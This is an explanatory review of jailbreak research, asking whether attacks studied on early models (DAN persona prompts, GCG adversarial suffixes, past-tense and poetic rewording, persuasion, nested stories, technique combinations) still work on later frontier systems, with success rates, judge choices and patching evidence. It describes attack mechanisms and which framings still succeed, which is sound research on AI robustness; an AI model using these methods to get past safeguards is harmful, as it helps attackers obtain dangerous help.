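# Do jailbreak findings from small early models still hold for later frontier systems?

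## What jailbreak studies test, and what it means for a finding to hold

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Users of ChatGPT began trading such prompts on social media soon after OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022. In 2023 academic researchers began building test sets and attack algorithms and measuring success rates. Most of their early experiments ran on small models that anyone could download, or on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A frontier system here means one of the most capable models available at a given date, together with the filters and monitoring its developer runs around it. The frontier systems of late 2026 are a different kind of target from the models in those early experiments. Much of the field's vocabulary, test material and standard attacks still comes from the early papers, so it matters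 which of their results hold for later systems.

### Refusal training and its gaps

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. This stage, called pretraining, leaves it able to produce harmful text along with everything else. Developers then train it to follow instructions and, through refusal training, to decline some of them. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI traditionally trained models to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent.

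That works well on openly malicious requests and badly on ambiguous ones. Yuan and colleagues give an example from o3, a 2025 OpenAI model. It answered in full when asked in neutral engineering language for the details of a pyrotechnic firing circuit, but refused when asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

A jailbreak deliberately exploits this sort of gap. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) calls jailbreaking a failure of invariance, because the model stops refusing when the surface of the prompt changes but the harmful intent stays the same. Attacks that share a mechanism belong to the same attack family, whatever their wording. A jailbreak is universal if it works across many harmful requests, and adaptive if the attacker redesigns it for a particular model or defence.

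### The parts of a 2023 study

A typical study had a list of harmful requests, a few target models (the models under attack), an attack, and a judge to decide which answers counted as successes. The most influential list, AdvBench, came from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), who created it to test an algorithm that searches for text to append to a request. Later studies reused the half of AdvBench that consists of harmful instructions. The paper reports 500 of these instructions, but later users counted 520.

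Their targets were typical too. They developed the attack on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, chiefly Vicuna and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so it was in some sense a small copy of GPT-3.5. An attack that uses access to a model's weights is called a white-box attack. Zou and colleagues then sent text optimised on Vicuna and a similar open model to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Google's PaLM-2. This was a black-box attack, because they could only submit inputs and read outputs. Success on a model other than the one an attack was developed on is called transfer.

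Later work has shown that AdvBench is a poor sample of what attackers want. *HarmBench* (2024), a later test set, counts only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 instructions contain the word "bomb" and none cover biological weapons. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that over 45% of the items were near-duplicates of another item. A model that has learned to refuse one bomb request is therefore credited for it many times, as is an attack that gets past that refusal.

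The requests are also worded unusually bluntly. Golchin and Wetter rewrote them to remove the giveaway phrases while keeping the intent, and the average success rate across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. That increase overstates the effect of the blunt wording, because the rewriting also moved real people and institutions into fictional settings such as a game world, which is itself an old jailbreak.

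Researchers kept using the list anyway. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reproduced 30 attacks from papers of 2023 to 2025, choosing only papers that used AdvBench or one other benchmark. For each attack, they matched the setting with the most recent GPT-family model in the original paper's main results. That model was GPT-4 or GPT-4o in 28 of the 30 cases.

The judge that decides whether a jailbreak succeeded can be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another model. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction as a success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six widely used automated judges, notes that they use different definitions of success, and a lenient definition can inflate results by counting useless answers as successes.

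From these parts comes the attack success rate: the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets an answer that counts as harmful under the study's scoring rule. If a study uses 100 requests and the judge passes answers to 31 of them, the rate is 31%. The denominator is requests, though, and a study may allow one try at each request or hundreds. Suppose every try at some request has a chance *p* of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

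1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 0.01, a single try succeeds 1% of the time. With 392 tries of the same request on the same model, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported 89% success for their own attack on a Llama-2 model and 31% for the method of Zou and colleagues. Huang and colleagues counted the best of 392 answers per request for their own attack, but only one answer per request for the other. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a set of plain requests, with no attack, to the smallest Llama-2 chat model. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes answers more random, and got a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 published attacks on that model had scored 88%, under a slightly different judge. Some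 of the success that early papers credited to clever attacks probably came from trying many times.

### Why jailbreaks work, according to Wei and colleagues

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt gave the most cited explanation of jailbreaks in *Jailbroken* (2023), which appeared the same summer as AdvBench. They proposed two ways refusal training fails, built attacks based on each, and tested 30 methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They labelled the answers by hand as harmful, refused or unclear.

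Researchers called one failure competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, an attacker might ask the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so instruction training favours obeying it, and a refusal is an unlikely continuation after that opening. This method got harmful answers from GPT-4 for 22% of 32 harmful requests. When the researchers replaced the agreement with a plain greeting, the rate fell to 6%. The drop supports the proposed mechanism, but it is only a drop from seven requests to two.

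The other failure was mismatched generalisation. Pretraining is much broader than refusal training, so a model acquires abilities that refusal training does not cover. The paper's clearest example was Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4, the more capable model, could read requests in Base64 and gave harmful answers to 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear because it mostly could not read the encoding.

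Wei and colleagues predicted from this that scale alone would not remove jailbreaks. Competing objectives come from what developers train the model to do, so a larger model trained the same way has the same conflict. Mismatched generalisation might get worse with scale, because refusal training must also cover each new ability. They argued that safety mechanisms would have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

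Later evidence mostly supports the view that scale alone does not make models resistant to jailbreaks. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) ran a conversational attack on ten models and found no significant relation between parameter count and attack success (a rank correlation of −0.12), though ten models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), which draws on testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that scores on capability benchmarks account for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Newer models tend to resist better. *JailMeter* (2026) re-ran 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates fell over time within each family. As with Base64, some small models looked safer because they could not follow a complicated attack. Developers have made models harder to jailbreak, but apparently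 more by working on the problem than by making the models bigger.

Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude, so their evidence for this explanation was indirect. Both categories are also so broad that almost any successful jailbreak will fit one of them after the fact. They are more useful for making predictions. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses the second category to predict that techniques a model resists one at a time should work in combination, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training.

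### Prompt, method and explanation

Wei and colleagues remark in passing that the attack principles that worked on GPT-3 also worked on GPT-4, though specific prompts needed changing. Arguments over whether a jailbreak "still works" often go wrong because people don't distinguish the principle from the prompt.

The prompt is the exact text sent to the model, and researchers test it by sending it again. It is usually the first thing to stop working, because a developer who has seen it can train the model against it or block it. Zou and colleagues told AI companies about their attack before publishing and warned that the printed examples "will likely cease to function", but they thought it unclear whether anyone could fix the underlying problem.

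The method is the procedure that produced the prompt, such as a search algorithm or a way of rewriting requests. To test a method on a new target, a researcher has to run it again and let it adapt to that target. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) says its value lies in providing a systematic way to find weaknesses, and predicts that its specific exploits will become less effective as developers update their models.

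The explanation is the claim about why the method worked. It holds if it correctly predicts what will succeed on models developed after it was proposed.

Even within one experiment, particular jailbreak prompts can fail while the explanation of why jailbreaks work still holds. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role play, and every role-play prompt that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. The model refused even a harmless question put that way. Yet a combination of other simple tricks got harmful answers to 84% of the same requests.

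The cases fall under three outcomes, which apply first of all to the method:

- Kept working: the method still gets harmful answers from recent frontier systems, perhaps after adaptation and at a higher cost, whether or not the original prompt does.
- Patched: the method worked on the frontier systems of its own day and later stopped, because developers trained against it or filtered it out.
- Never worked beyond weak models: the successes came from small or lightly defended targets, and nobody showed anything comparable on the frontier systems of the same period.

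When an old attack fails, outsiders often have trouble telling whether the developer patched the model or the attack was poorly replicated. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice. The average success rate was 66.5% when they worked from the paper's text alone and 86.3% when they could also consult the original code. A researcher who re-implements an old attack from its description and sees it fail may therefore have learned little about the target model. Developers also update models without notice, so careful studies name the snapshot they tested, which is a fixed, dated version of a model. Zou and colleagues, for instance, tested the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4.

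### How the target has changed

Models have since changed in more important ways than size. Many now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to consult its written safety policies in that reasoning. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* found one model substantially harder to break with extended reasoning on. It is unclear how much reasoning helps in general. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites work on poorly aligned reasoning models that recognise a harmful prompt and lean towards refusing through most of their reasoning, but lose that tendency just before the answer begins.

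The training goal has also changed. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues replaced the reward for refusing correctly with the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety. An unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, while a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can still score well. A judge that treats everything short of a refusal as a success will count these safe partial answers as successful jailbreaks. Models now also use tools, so the harmful help may be an action, such as running code, whereas in 2023 it was nearly always text.

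What a jailbreak study tests also depends on the safeguards around the model. In 2023, Zou and colleagues already suspected that Claude's chat interface had a content filter. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) described developers as adopting layered safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring. One common layer is the safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks harmful exchanges. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, defines a jailbreak as any technique that gets past the whole set of safeguards, a stricter standard than getting past refusal training alone.

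Frontier systems differ widely by that measure. FAR.AI's testers put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, and found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Newer models are not always harder to jailbreak. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared three Anthropic models on the same two automated attacks, which succeeded most often against the newest, Fable 5.1, at 8.19% compared with 2.72% for its predecessor, Fable 5.

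## Role-play and rewording prompts

Many early prompts that ChatGPT users shared relied on role play. They belong to a larger family of attacks that keep the harmful request readable but change its setting or wording. The attacker might use a persona, a story, an argument for complying, a different tense or a poem. All of these attacks are black-box, and most take no technical skill.

### "Do Anything Now"

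In the best-known early prompts, users told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", who did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. Some versions gave the character points and took some away for each refusal. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

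The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by how similar their text was. The original DAN prompt and its close variants formed the earliest group and spread the most widely. Another large group added the claim that ChatGPT was running in a "developer mode". These prompts averaged 934 tokens (word pieces), compared with 426 for the DAN group.

Shen and colleagues then took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups and combined them with 390 questions on topics that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They tested these combinations on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and three small open models. The average success rate was 68.5% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the best prompt exceeded 99% on each.

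The averages overstate the effect of the jailbreak prompts. Without any jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions and GPT-4 answered 44%, because the set included requests for legal opinions and political lobbying, which the models mostly helped with. Questions about illegal activity are a fairer test. GPT-3.5 answered 5% of those when asked plainly, 52% with the average jailbreak and all of them with the best one.

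The same study found evidence that OpenAI patched the prompts during 2023. Their average success rate was 68.5% on the March snapshot of GPT-3.5 and 67.1% on the June snapshot, but only 10.3% on the November snapshot. The best prompt's rate fell from 99.8% to 47.7%. The November model still answered the study's questions as often as before when they were asked without a jailbreak prompt. It also refused to do simple arithmetic when the researchers put the sum inside one of the failed prompts. OpenAI had apparently found a way to recognise the prompts without changing how the model handled the questions themselves.

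This defence was sensitive to wording. Random typos in 10% of the words brought the best prompt's success rate back up to 85.7%, and machine translation into Chinese and back brought it to 60%. The average prompt's success rate recovered much less, to between 27% and 39% depending on the method.

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) retested old persona prompts on a wider range of models. It tried the three most popular prompts from a jailbreak-sharing site with 160 forbidden questions. The table gives results for two of these prompts on six of the nine models. The two are AIM, a Machiavelli-themed persona, and Developer Mode v2, which is related to the prompts described above.

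| Target model | Plain question | AIM | Developer Mode v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 44% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 62% | 51% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 31% | 13% | 20% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 100% | 52% |

An attacker would have had more success on the Llama models without the jailbreak. Chu and colleagues suggest that Meta had trained these models to reject such prompts whatever question came with them, which matches GPT-3.5's refusal of the arithmetic questions. AIM worked every time on DeepSeek-V3, the newest model in the test. Whether a prompt still works therefore depends more on whether the developer has trained the particular model against it than on the prompt's age.

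The 99% for GPT-3.5 probably comes from an old snapshot. Chu and colleagues also ran their attacks every two weeks from January to August 2024, and the success rate of the persona prompts on GPT-3.5 dropped sharply in mid-February, when OpenAI pointed the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" at a new snapshot. Until then, anyone testing under that name got the June 2023 version. Results were much steadier on GPT-4, whose snapshot did not change during the period.

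Fixed persona prompts are also easy to filter. When Chu and colleagues put Prompt-Guard, a lightweight classifier from Meta, in front of the models, the average success rate of all three prompts fell to zero.

### Nested stories and persuasion

Academic researchers developed the same ideas into more general methods. In *DeepInception*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked models to write a story whose characters create their own stories, several layers deep, with the harmful task as something for the characters to discuss. They drew on Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which volunteers gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter urged them on. The researchers argued that a nested story similarly leads a model to follow instructions regardless of how dangerous its answer is.

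*DeepInception* reports average harmfulness scores of 41.6% for GPT-4, 46.4% for GPT-4o and 71.2% for the small open model Vicuna. These are not success rates. A GPT-4 judge rated the answers on a five-point scale and the researchers converted the average to a percentage, so apparently a flat refusal counts as 20% and GPT-4's answers averaged about 2 out of 5. On a second set of requests, the same template scored just under 23% on both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which is barely distinguishable from refusal. A version in which another model asked follow-up questions scored 42.0% and 57.4% respectively on those requests.

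Simple defences largely stopped the basic template on the stronger models. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly cut the scores on the first set to 21.6% for GPT-4 and 20.8% for GPT-4o, while Vicuna's stayed at 66.0%. Li and colleagues could not run a large test on OpenAI's o1 and showed one success, a plan for cutting down a stop sign. The published template therefore had limited success on frontier models even when it was new.

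The Milgram explanation has little direct support. Li and colleagues found that Llama 2 was more likely to continue with harmful text after the nested story, and that layers and a fictional scene worked better together than either alone. But both results would also be expected if the story merely made a refusal an unlikely next sentence, as in the competing-objectives account of Wei and colleagues, so these experiments can't show whether obedience to authority plays any part.

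Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, made requests without a fictional setting and gave the model reasons to comply. They compiled 40 persuasion techniques from social science research, such as logical appeals, expert endorsement and emotional appeals. They trained a copy of GPT-3.5 to rewrite any harmful request using a chosen technique. In an initial test on GPT-3.5, logical appeals and appeals to authority were among the most effective techniques, and threats were among the least effective.

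Their main result was a success rate of at least 92% on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 10 trials. But each trial could go through all 40 techniques, stopping when one worked, so an attacker could send up to 400 prompts for a single request. With three trials, or up to 120 prompts, the rates were 68%, 86% and 88% respectively. The judging was strict, and only answers with the top harmfulness score counted as successes.

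Li and colleagues tested persuasion prompts as a comparison for their own method, using the same GPT-4 snapshot as Zeng and colleagues. GPT-4's answers averaged only 30.4% on their harmfulness scale. The two studies used different measures, and Zeng and colleagues had trained their rewriting model on prompts that had already worked, which they did not release openly. Still, the gap suggests that much of the original success came from persistence and a well-trained rewriter, and less from persuasion itself.

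Zeng and colleagues also found that persuasion worked more readily on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, and suggested that more capable models are more open to persuasion because they understand it better. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin because it comes from two models from one company. Persuasion had a 0% success rate in three trials on the two Claude models they tested, so being able to follow an argument did not make every model vulnerable to it. The other attacks in the comparison succeeded at most 4% of the time on those models, so Anthropic's training seems to have been stronger in general at that time.

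### The past tense

The simplest attack in the family comes from *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* by Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024). They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword harmful requests as questions about how people had done the same thing in the past. They allowed up to 20 rewordings for each of 100 requests and counted a success if any of them got a harmful answer.

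On GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 1% for plain requests to 88% with 20 rewordings per request. A single rewording succeeded 57% of the time. If every try had had an independent 57% chance, 20 tries would have worked on practically all requests, so some requests must have been much harder than others. The attack was weakest on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think that such requests contain telltale words that remain in any tense.

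The 88% figure comes from a GPT-4 judge. The rate was 65% with a Llama 3 judge and 73% with a rule-based one, still a very large effect for so small a change. With the GPT-4 judge, the rate was 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 27% on Llama 3 8B and 74% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In this case the small open model was the hardest to break, so a researcher who tested only that model would have underestimated the problem.

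Reasoning before answering didn't help much either. The attack's success rate was 84% on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview, although the answers were often vaguer and less useful to an attacker. In successful cases, the summaries of o1's reasoning often included a warning that the request might be harmful, but the model then answered it as a historical question. OpenAI's input filter for these models had much the same weakness, blocking 78% of the plain requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

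The result is informative because refusal training does generalise in other ways. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite evidence that it often carries over from one language to another, which seems a bigger change than switching tense. They also tried the future tense, which was less effective, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data may have contained more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about history as less harmful. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

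The researchers then tested whether training could teach a model to refuse past-tense requests. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of ordinary conversations and past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and attacked it with the other 50 requests. When refusals made up 2% of the mixture, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and at 5% it fell to zero.

The downside was more refusals of harmless requests. On a set of borderline but acceptable requests, the refusal rate rose from 3% to 6% with the smaller amount and to 22% with the larger one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected that more data would improve this trade-off.

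The retrained model had learned to refuse past-tense requests even on subjects that were not in its new training data. Refusals therefore generalised across subjects once the training covered the form of the request. The original training had not generalised to the past tense. That failure is close to what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalisation, but the experiment also shows that a few hundred examples can repair a particular gap. However, the developer has to know about the gap first, and there is no obvious limit to the number of ways to rephrase a request.

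### Poems

Poetry was another such gap. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote harmful requests as verse and sent them to 25 proprietary and open-weight models. Their hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, and more than 90% of the time on some developers' models. Ordinary harmful requests that a model had converted into verse succeeded about 43% of the time, still well above the rate for the same kind of request in prose.

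The 43% figure is probably the better guide to how well the method generally works. The hand-written poems were a curated set, and people who write poems to get past a model may drop the ones that seem weak. Automatic conversion reduces this kind of selection, and an attacker who can't write good poems would use it too. Both kinds of attack used a single message with no prior conversation, and the method worked on requests about weapons, manipulation and cyberattacks.

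*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) connects this result to the work of Wei and colleagues and interprets it as a failure to recognise harmful intent in text that doesn't look like instructional prose. That fits the past-tense result well. The explanation is more useful for predicting that some untried style will work than for predicting which one. For example, a researcher could not have used it to predict that the past tense would work better than the future tense.

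The older device of fiction was still in use in 2026, as part of Golchin and Wetter's successful rewriting of AdvBench.

### Old framings in new combinations

Many researchers now hold that the individual prompts no longer work but that reframing as a general method still does. The best test of this on recent frontier systems is in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report behind FAR.AI's leaderboard. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online communities. These include role play, stories, personas, false claims of authority, encodings, invented conversation history and scripted follow-up messages.

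They rarely copied a public prompt word for word, because they expected developers to have patched the widely circulated texts. Instead they wrote new prompts that used the same mechanism. This choice is weak evidence that verbatim prompts have stopped working, but it also means that the study did not test them. Direct retests of the DAN prompts on 2026 systems are hard to find.

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-chosen ones on four leading models. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They found 63 random and 385 expert-chosen universal combinations on Grok 4.5, and 18 random and 231 expert-chosen ones on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or their predecessors, Claude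 Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Known framings still easily jailbroke two of the four frontier systems when they were reworded and combined well. Adding more techniques was not enough by itself, because random combinations often included some that had no effect or lowered the success rate. The experts relied on a small set of techniques that each raised it. They had not tailored their choices to any one model, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

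The totals don't show how much of the success came from reframing, since many combinations also used other kinds of technique. In 2023, a combination without any role play jailbroke Claude v1.3, so personas and stories in particular may not explain the 2026 results.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are also a qualification, because they show that a developer can build a system that withstands a broad sample of public techniques, including new variants. Nobody had shown this for this family of attacks in 2023. The zeros do not prove that reframing is useless against these two systems, since Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Patches can also be narrow. Expert combinations produced 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, yet in the other four areas the newer model did no better or did worse.

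Judged by the three outcomes, reframing as a method kept working, though by mid-2026 the evidence comes from the less well-defended frontier systems. Some developers of closed models patched their systems against the DAN prompts. Of the explanations, mismatched generalisation has held up best, because new prompt styles kept working long after Wei and colleagues proposed it.

Individual jailbreak prompts usually stop working over time, but open-weight models are an exception. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI found that a single fixed text could get harmful answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro across many different requests. DeepSeek can train its next model to refuse that text, but it cannot patch the copies people have already downloaded. A prompt that works on those copies today will keep working as long as people run them without a filter.

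## Text suffixes optimised on open models

Instead of writing a persona prompt or a poem by hand, an attacker who has downloaded a model can use an algorithm to search for text that gets past its refusals. The best-known such algorithm is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 in the same paper as AdvBench. It produces a suffix, a short string of mostly meaningless text that the attacker adds after a harmful request. The search needs a model's weights, but the suffix is plain text that anyone can paste into another chatbot. The paper became famous because suffixes found on small open models often also jailbroke GPT-3.5 and, less frequently, GPT-4.

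### How the search works

GCG looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to open its reply by agreeing, rather than one that makes it write a particular set of harmful instructions. The target opening starts with "Sure" and repeats the request, because a suffix could otherwise make "Sure" likely by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke. Zou and colleagues found that a model that has started by agreeing to the request usually goes on to give the harmful content. Wei and colleagues exploited the same tendency by asking for a cheerful opening.

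Call the request *q*, the suffix *s* and the desired opening *t*, made up of tokens *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on. The algorithm tries to minimise this loss:

*L*(*s*) = −log *p*(*t* | *q*, *s*) = −∑ᵢ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *q*, *s*, *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to the text. The loss falls as the agreeing opening becomes more likely, from about 6.9 if the model would open this way one time in 1,000 to about 0.7 if it would do so half the time.

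Text is hard to optimise because it changes in whole tokens, whereas an attacker can adjust each pixel of an image slightly. A suffix of 20 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 has 640,000 possible single-token changes, too many to try at every step. GCG uses the gradient of the loss to estimate how much each change would help. It shortlists the most promising replacements, runs the model on a random sample of them to get their exact losses, keeps the best one and repeats. Zou and colleagues summed the losses over 25 requests to find a universal suffix, and over several models to make it more likely to transfer.

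A universal suffix tested on the same model it was optimised on worked for 98% of 100 new requests on the small Vicuna model and 84% on the small Llama-2 chat model. An older algorithm, AutoPrompt, which chooses in advance which position to change at each step, did as well on Vicuna but reached only 35% on Llama-2. Vicuna was evidently an easy target, so success on it was weak evidence of an attack's strength.

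### Transfer to the commercial models of 2023

Zou and colleagues then sent 388 new requests to commercial models, each followed by a suffix they had optimised on Vicuna alone or on both Vicuna and Guanaco, another open chat model. The table shows the success rates.

| What the researchers sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
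| Request, asking for a reply that starts "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The best-known figures come from the last row, where a request counted as a success if any of four suffixes worked. The paper's text gives somewhat higher figures for the two GPT models, 87.9% and 53.6%. The 66% for PaLM-2 allows up to 32 answers per request, because the researchers drew eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. The fourth suffix was the other three joined together, and on its own it worked on 79.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5. None of the three short suffixes worked on as many as half of the requests on any commercial model, but their results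 are still notable because they were near-gibberish strings that nobody had optimised on those models.

The attack worked on Claude 2 for only 2.1% of requests, or about eight out of 388. Zou and colleagues had some success against Claude 2 when they first drew it into a word game, but that adds a second attack. So even when the paper came out, the suffixes transferred to only some developers' best models.

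The researchers suggested that transfer to the GPT models was high because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. This explains only some of the results in the table, since PaLM-2 was vulnerable without any such connection, and adding Guanaco to the search raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%. Success on the commercial models also declined in the second half of a long search, even though the loss on the open models kept falling slightly. This suggests that the suffix was becoming too specialised to the open models it was optimised on.

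### Open models with preference training

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the transfer claim on 13 open models. They repeated the search with the same combinations of source models as Zou and colleagues, made three suffixes from each combination, and measured how much the suffixes raised the rate of harmful answers compared with requests without a suffix.

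The results depended on how developers had trained the target. Some open models had only learned to imitate example answers, while Llama-2-Chat, Google's Gemma and Starling had also had preference training, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. The suffixes transferred to several, but not all, of the models trained only by imitation. On the versions of the other three with about 7 billion parameters, the average increase was zero, except for a slightly different version of Starling.

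Meade and colleagues then ran the search on the preference-trained models themselves, to check whether Vicuna was simply a bad source. None of the nine sources they tried produced suffixes that transferred consistently to other models. Suffixes from the 7B Llama-2 chat model did not reliably jailbreak the 13B version, or vice versa, although Meta had trained the two in much the same way.

The search also often failed on the source model, which limits what we can conclude about transfer from this result. Suffixes optimised on the 13B Llama-2 model raised that model's harmful-answer rate by only 4 percentage points on average. Of three suffixes optimised on both Llama-2 models together, two got no harmful answers from either, so there was little reason to expect those two to work on other models. Meade and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours per search. They claimed only that GCG does not reliably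 find transferable suffixes, not that none exist.

One of their experiments helps to explain the 2023 results. They trained a base Llama-2 model to imitate the answers of Llama-2-Chat. The copy refused plain harmful requests almost as consistently as the original, giving harmful answers to 0.2% of them across five test sets. But GCG broke the copy within the first few steps of the search, while the original was slow and difficult to break. The copy had learned when to refuse without acquiring the original's resistance to attack. Vicuna was likewise trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers, so success on Vicuna was weak evidence of how hard it would be to attack ChatGPT directly.

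Meade and colleagues gave Llama-2 and Starling a system message telling them to be safe. This could explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it, because Gemma resisted without any such message and the imitation of Llama-2-Chat was vulnerable even though its training had included the message.

In *Beyond Suffixes* (2026), Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan found a similar split among five older open models of about the same size. They tried each string both before and after the request and counted a success if either position worked. Strings optimised on other models succeeded 52–73% of the time on Vicuna and 31–59% on Mistral, but at most 5% on Qwen2.5 and 1% on Llama-2. These rates include any requests the target would have answered without an attack, so they may overstate transfer to the weaker models.

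Whether a suffix worked depended much more on the target model than on the model it was optimised on. Suffixes optimised on a small DeepSeek model worked on that model only 12% of the time, but on Vicuna 61% of the time. Anyone who measured transfer mainly on targets like Vicuna would have concluded that transfer was common.

Researchers agree that adversarial suffixes sometimes transfer between models, but they still disagree about whether an attacker can count on it. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* calls transfer "surprising and empirically well-established" in its abstract and tries to explain when it happens. That description is compatible with the findings of Meade and colleagues if it means only that transfer sometimes occurs.

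Some of the variation may come from how similarly two models represent prompts internally. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, measured this similarity across 20 open models. Greater similarity was strongly associated with more transfer between models from the same family (rank correlation 0.91), but with less transfer between models from different families (−0.34). They excluded some models as outliers, and the negative correlation fits badly with their view that attacks in general transfer because models share internal structure. Still, the results suggest that an attacker would do best to start from a close relative of the target.

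### Larger models and stricter judges

Few early studies ran GCG directly on large models, because the search has to run the model many thousands of times. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, tried it on a 0.5B Qwen model, a 1B Llama model and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They scored the answers to AdvBench requests both with the usual keyword method, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and with GPT-4o as the judge.

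Keyword scoring gave success rates of 93.3% for the Qwen model and 68.7% for the Llama model, while scoring by GPT-4o gave 62.6% and 39.9%. Many of the apparent successes therefore contained no recognisable refusal but nothing harmful either. Zou and colleagues also used a keyword list, as Meade and colleagues point out, so the 2023 success rates are probably too high as well. For suffixes optimised separately for each request, Zou and colleagues reported 56% on the 7B Llama-2 chat model, while Eddoubi and colleagues got 40% with GPT-4 as the judge.

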